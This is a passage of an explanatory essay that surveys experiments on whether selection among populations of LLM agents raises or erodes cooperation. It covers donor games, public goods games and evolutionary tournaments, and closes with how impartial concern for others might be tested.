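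The late start also requires a simulated ape. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. An ape's brain has tens of billions, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change with experience. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, would have designers imitate the brain's mechanisms for empathy and love in artificial agents, test the agents in closed simulations and improve the design. This would avoid re-running evolution from an ancestor, but the designers would already have to know which mechanisms produce human kindness.

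### Cooperation among artificial agents

Researchers have begun to put populations of AI agents through something like selection. Most recent experiments use large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of human text, including stories, laws and moral arguments. These agents therefore start much closer to human values than the simple programs that evolved into parasites in Tierra.

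In a 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had LLM agents play a game in which they could repeatedly give resources to one another. In each of ten generations, the top half survived (one bit of selection) and gave advice to new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises the results: under the same selection, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

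Selection might not have caused these changes. A model may tend to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, whether or not selection favors generosity. The market experiment tests for this with a neutral condition that has no selection. If cooperation rose just as much there, the rewriting would be the cause. Kwa's breeders would face the same problem, and might credit their own choices for a change that would have happened anyway.

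Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups. They told three models to write strategies that were either collective or selfish in attitude, and had each model turn its strategies into code. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games. In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all *n* players, so

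payoff = 2 × (number of contributors) / *n*, plus 1 for a player who keeps the unit

Each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back only 2/*n* of it, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

The team then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with low payoffs. Because selection favored individual payoffs, the result doesn't show what would happen if breeders selected for the welfare of the whole group. It does suggest that a cooperative start can disappear when nobody is breeding for cooperation.

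Other experiments find that results depend on the model. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) put agents in charge of a shared resource and instructed them to be altruistic or selfish. In a harsh environment, the models differed significantly in how long their societies survived, but the share of altruists had no consistent effect. In *CoopEval* (2026), several models began in equal numbers and the population shifted toward those that earned more. In one case, GPT-4o and two others eventually died out. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that better reasoning will make aggressive strategies more effective and so reduce the advantage of cooperating. If so, breeders might see cooperation weaken as their creatures became more intelligent.

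Few of these experiments test how agents treat outsiders. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closest. It measures how often agents cooperate with a partner they have just met, and reports that repeated play combined with competition between groups raised cooperation, including at first meetings. This resembles the theory that rivalry between human groups encouraged cooperation within them. But a new partner in a tournament can still affect an agent's score, whereas humans might have nothing to offer a superintelligent successor. To test for impartial concern, researchers would have to let agents make a real sacrifice, with no audience, to help someone who could never repay them. They would then have to check whether the agents had merely learned from human writing that helping was the expected answer.
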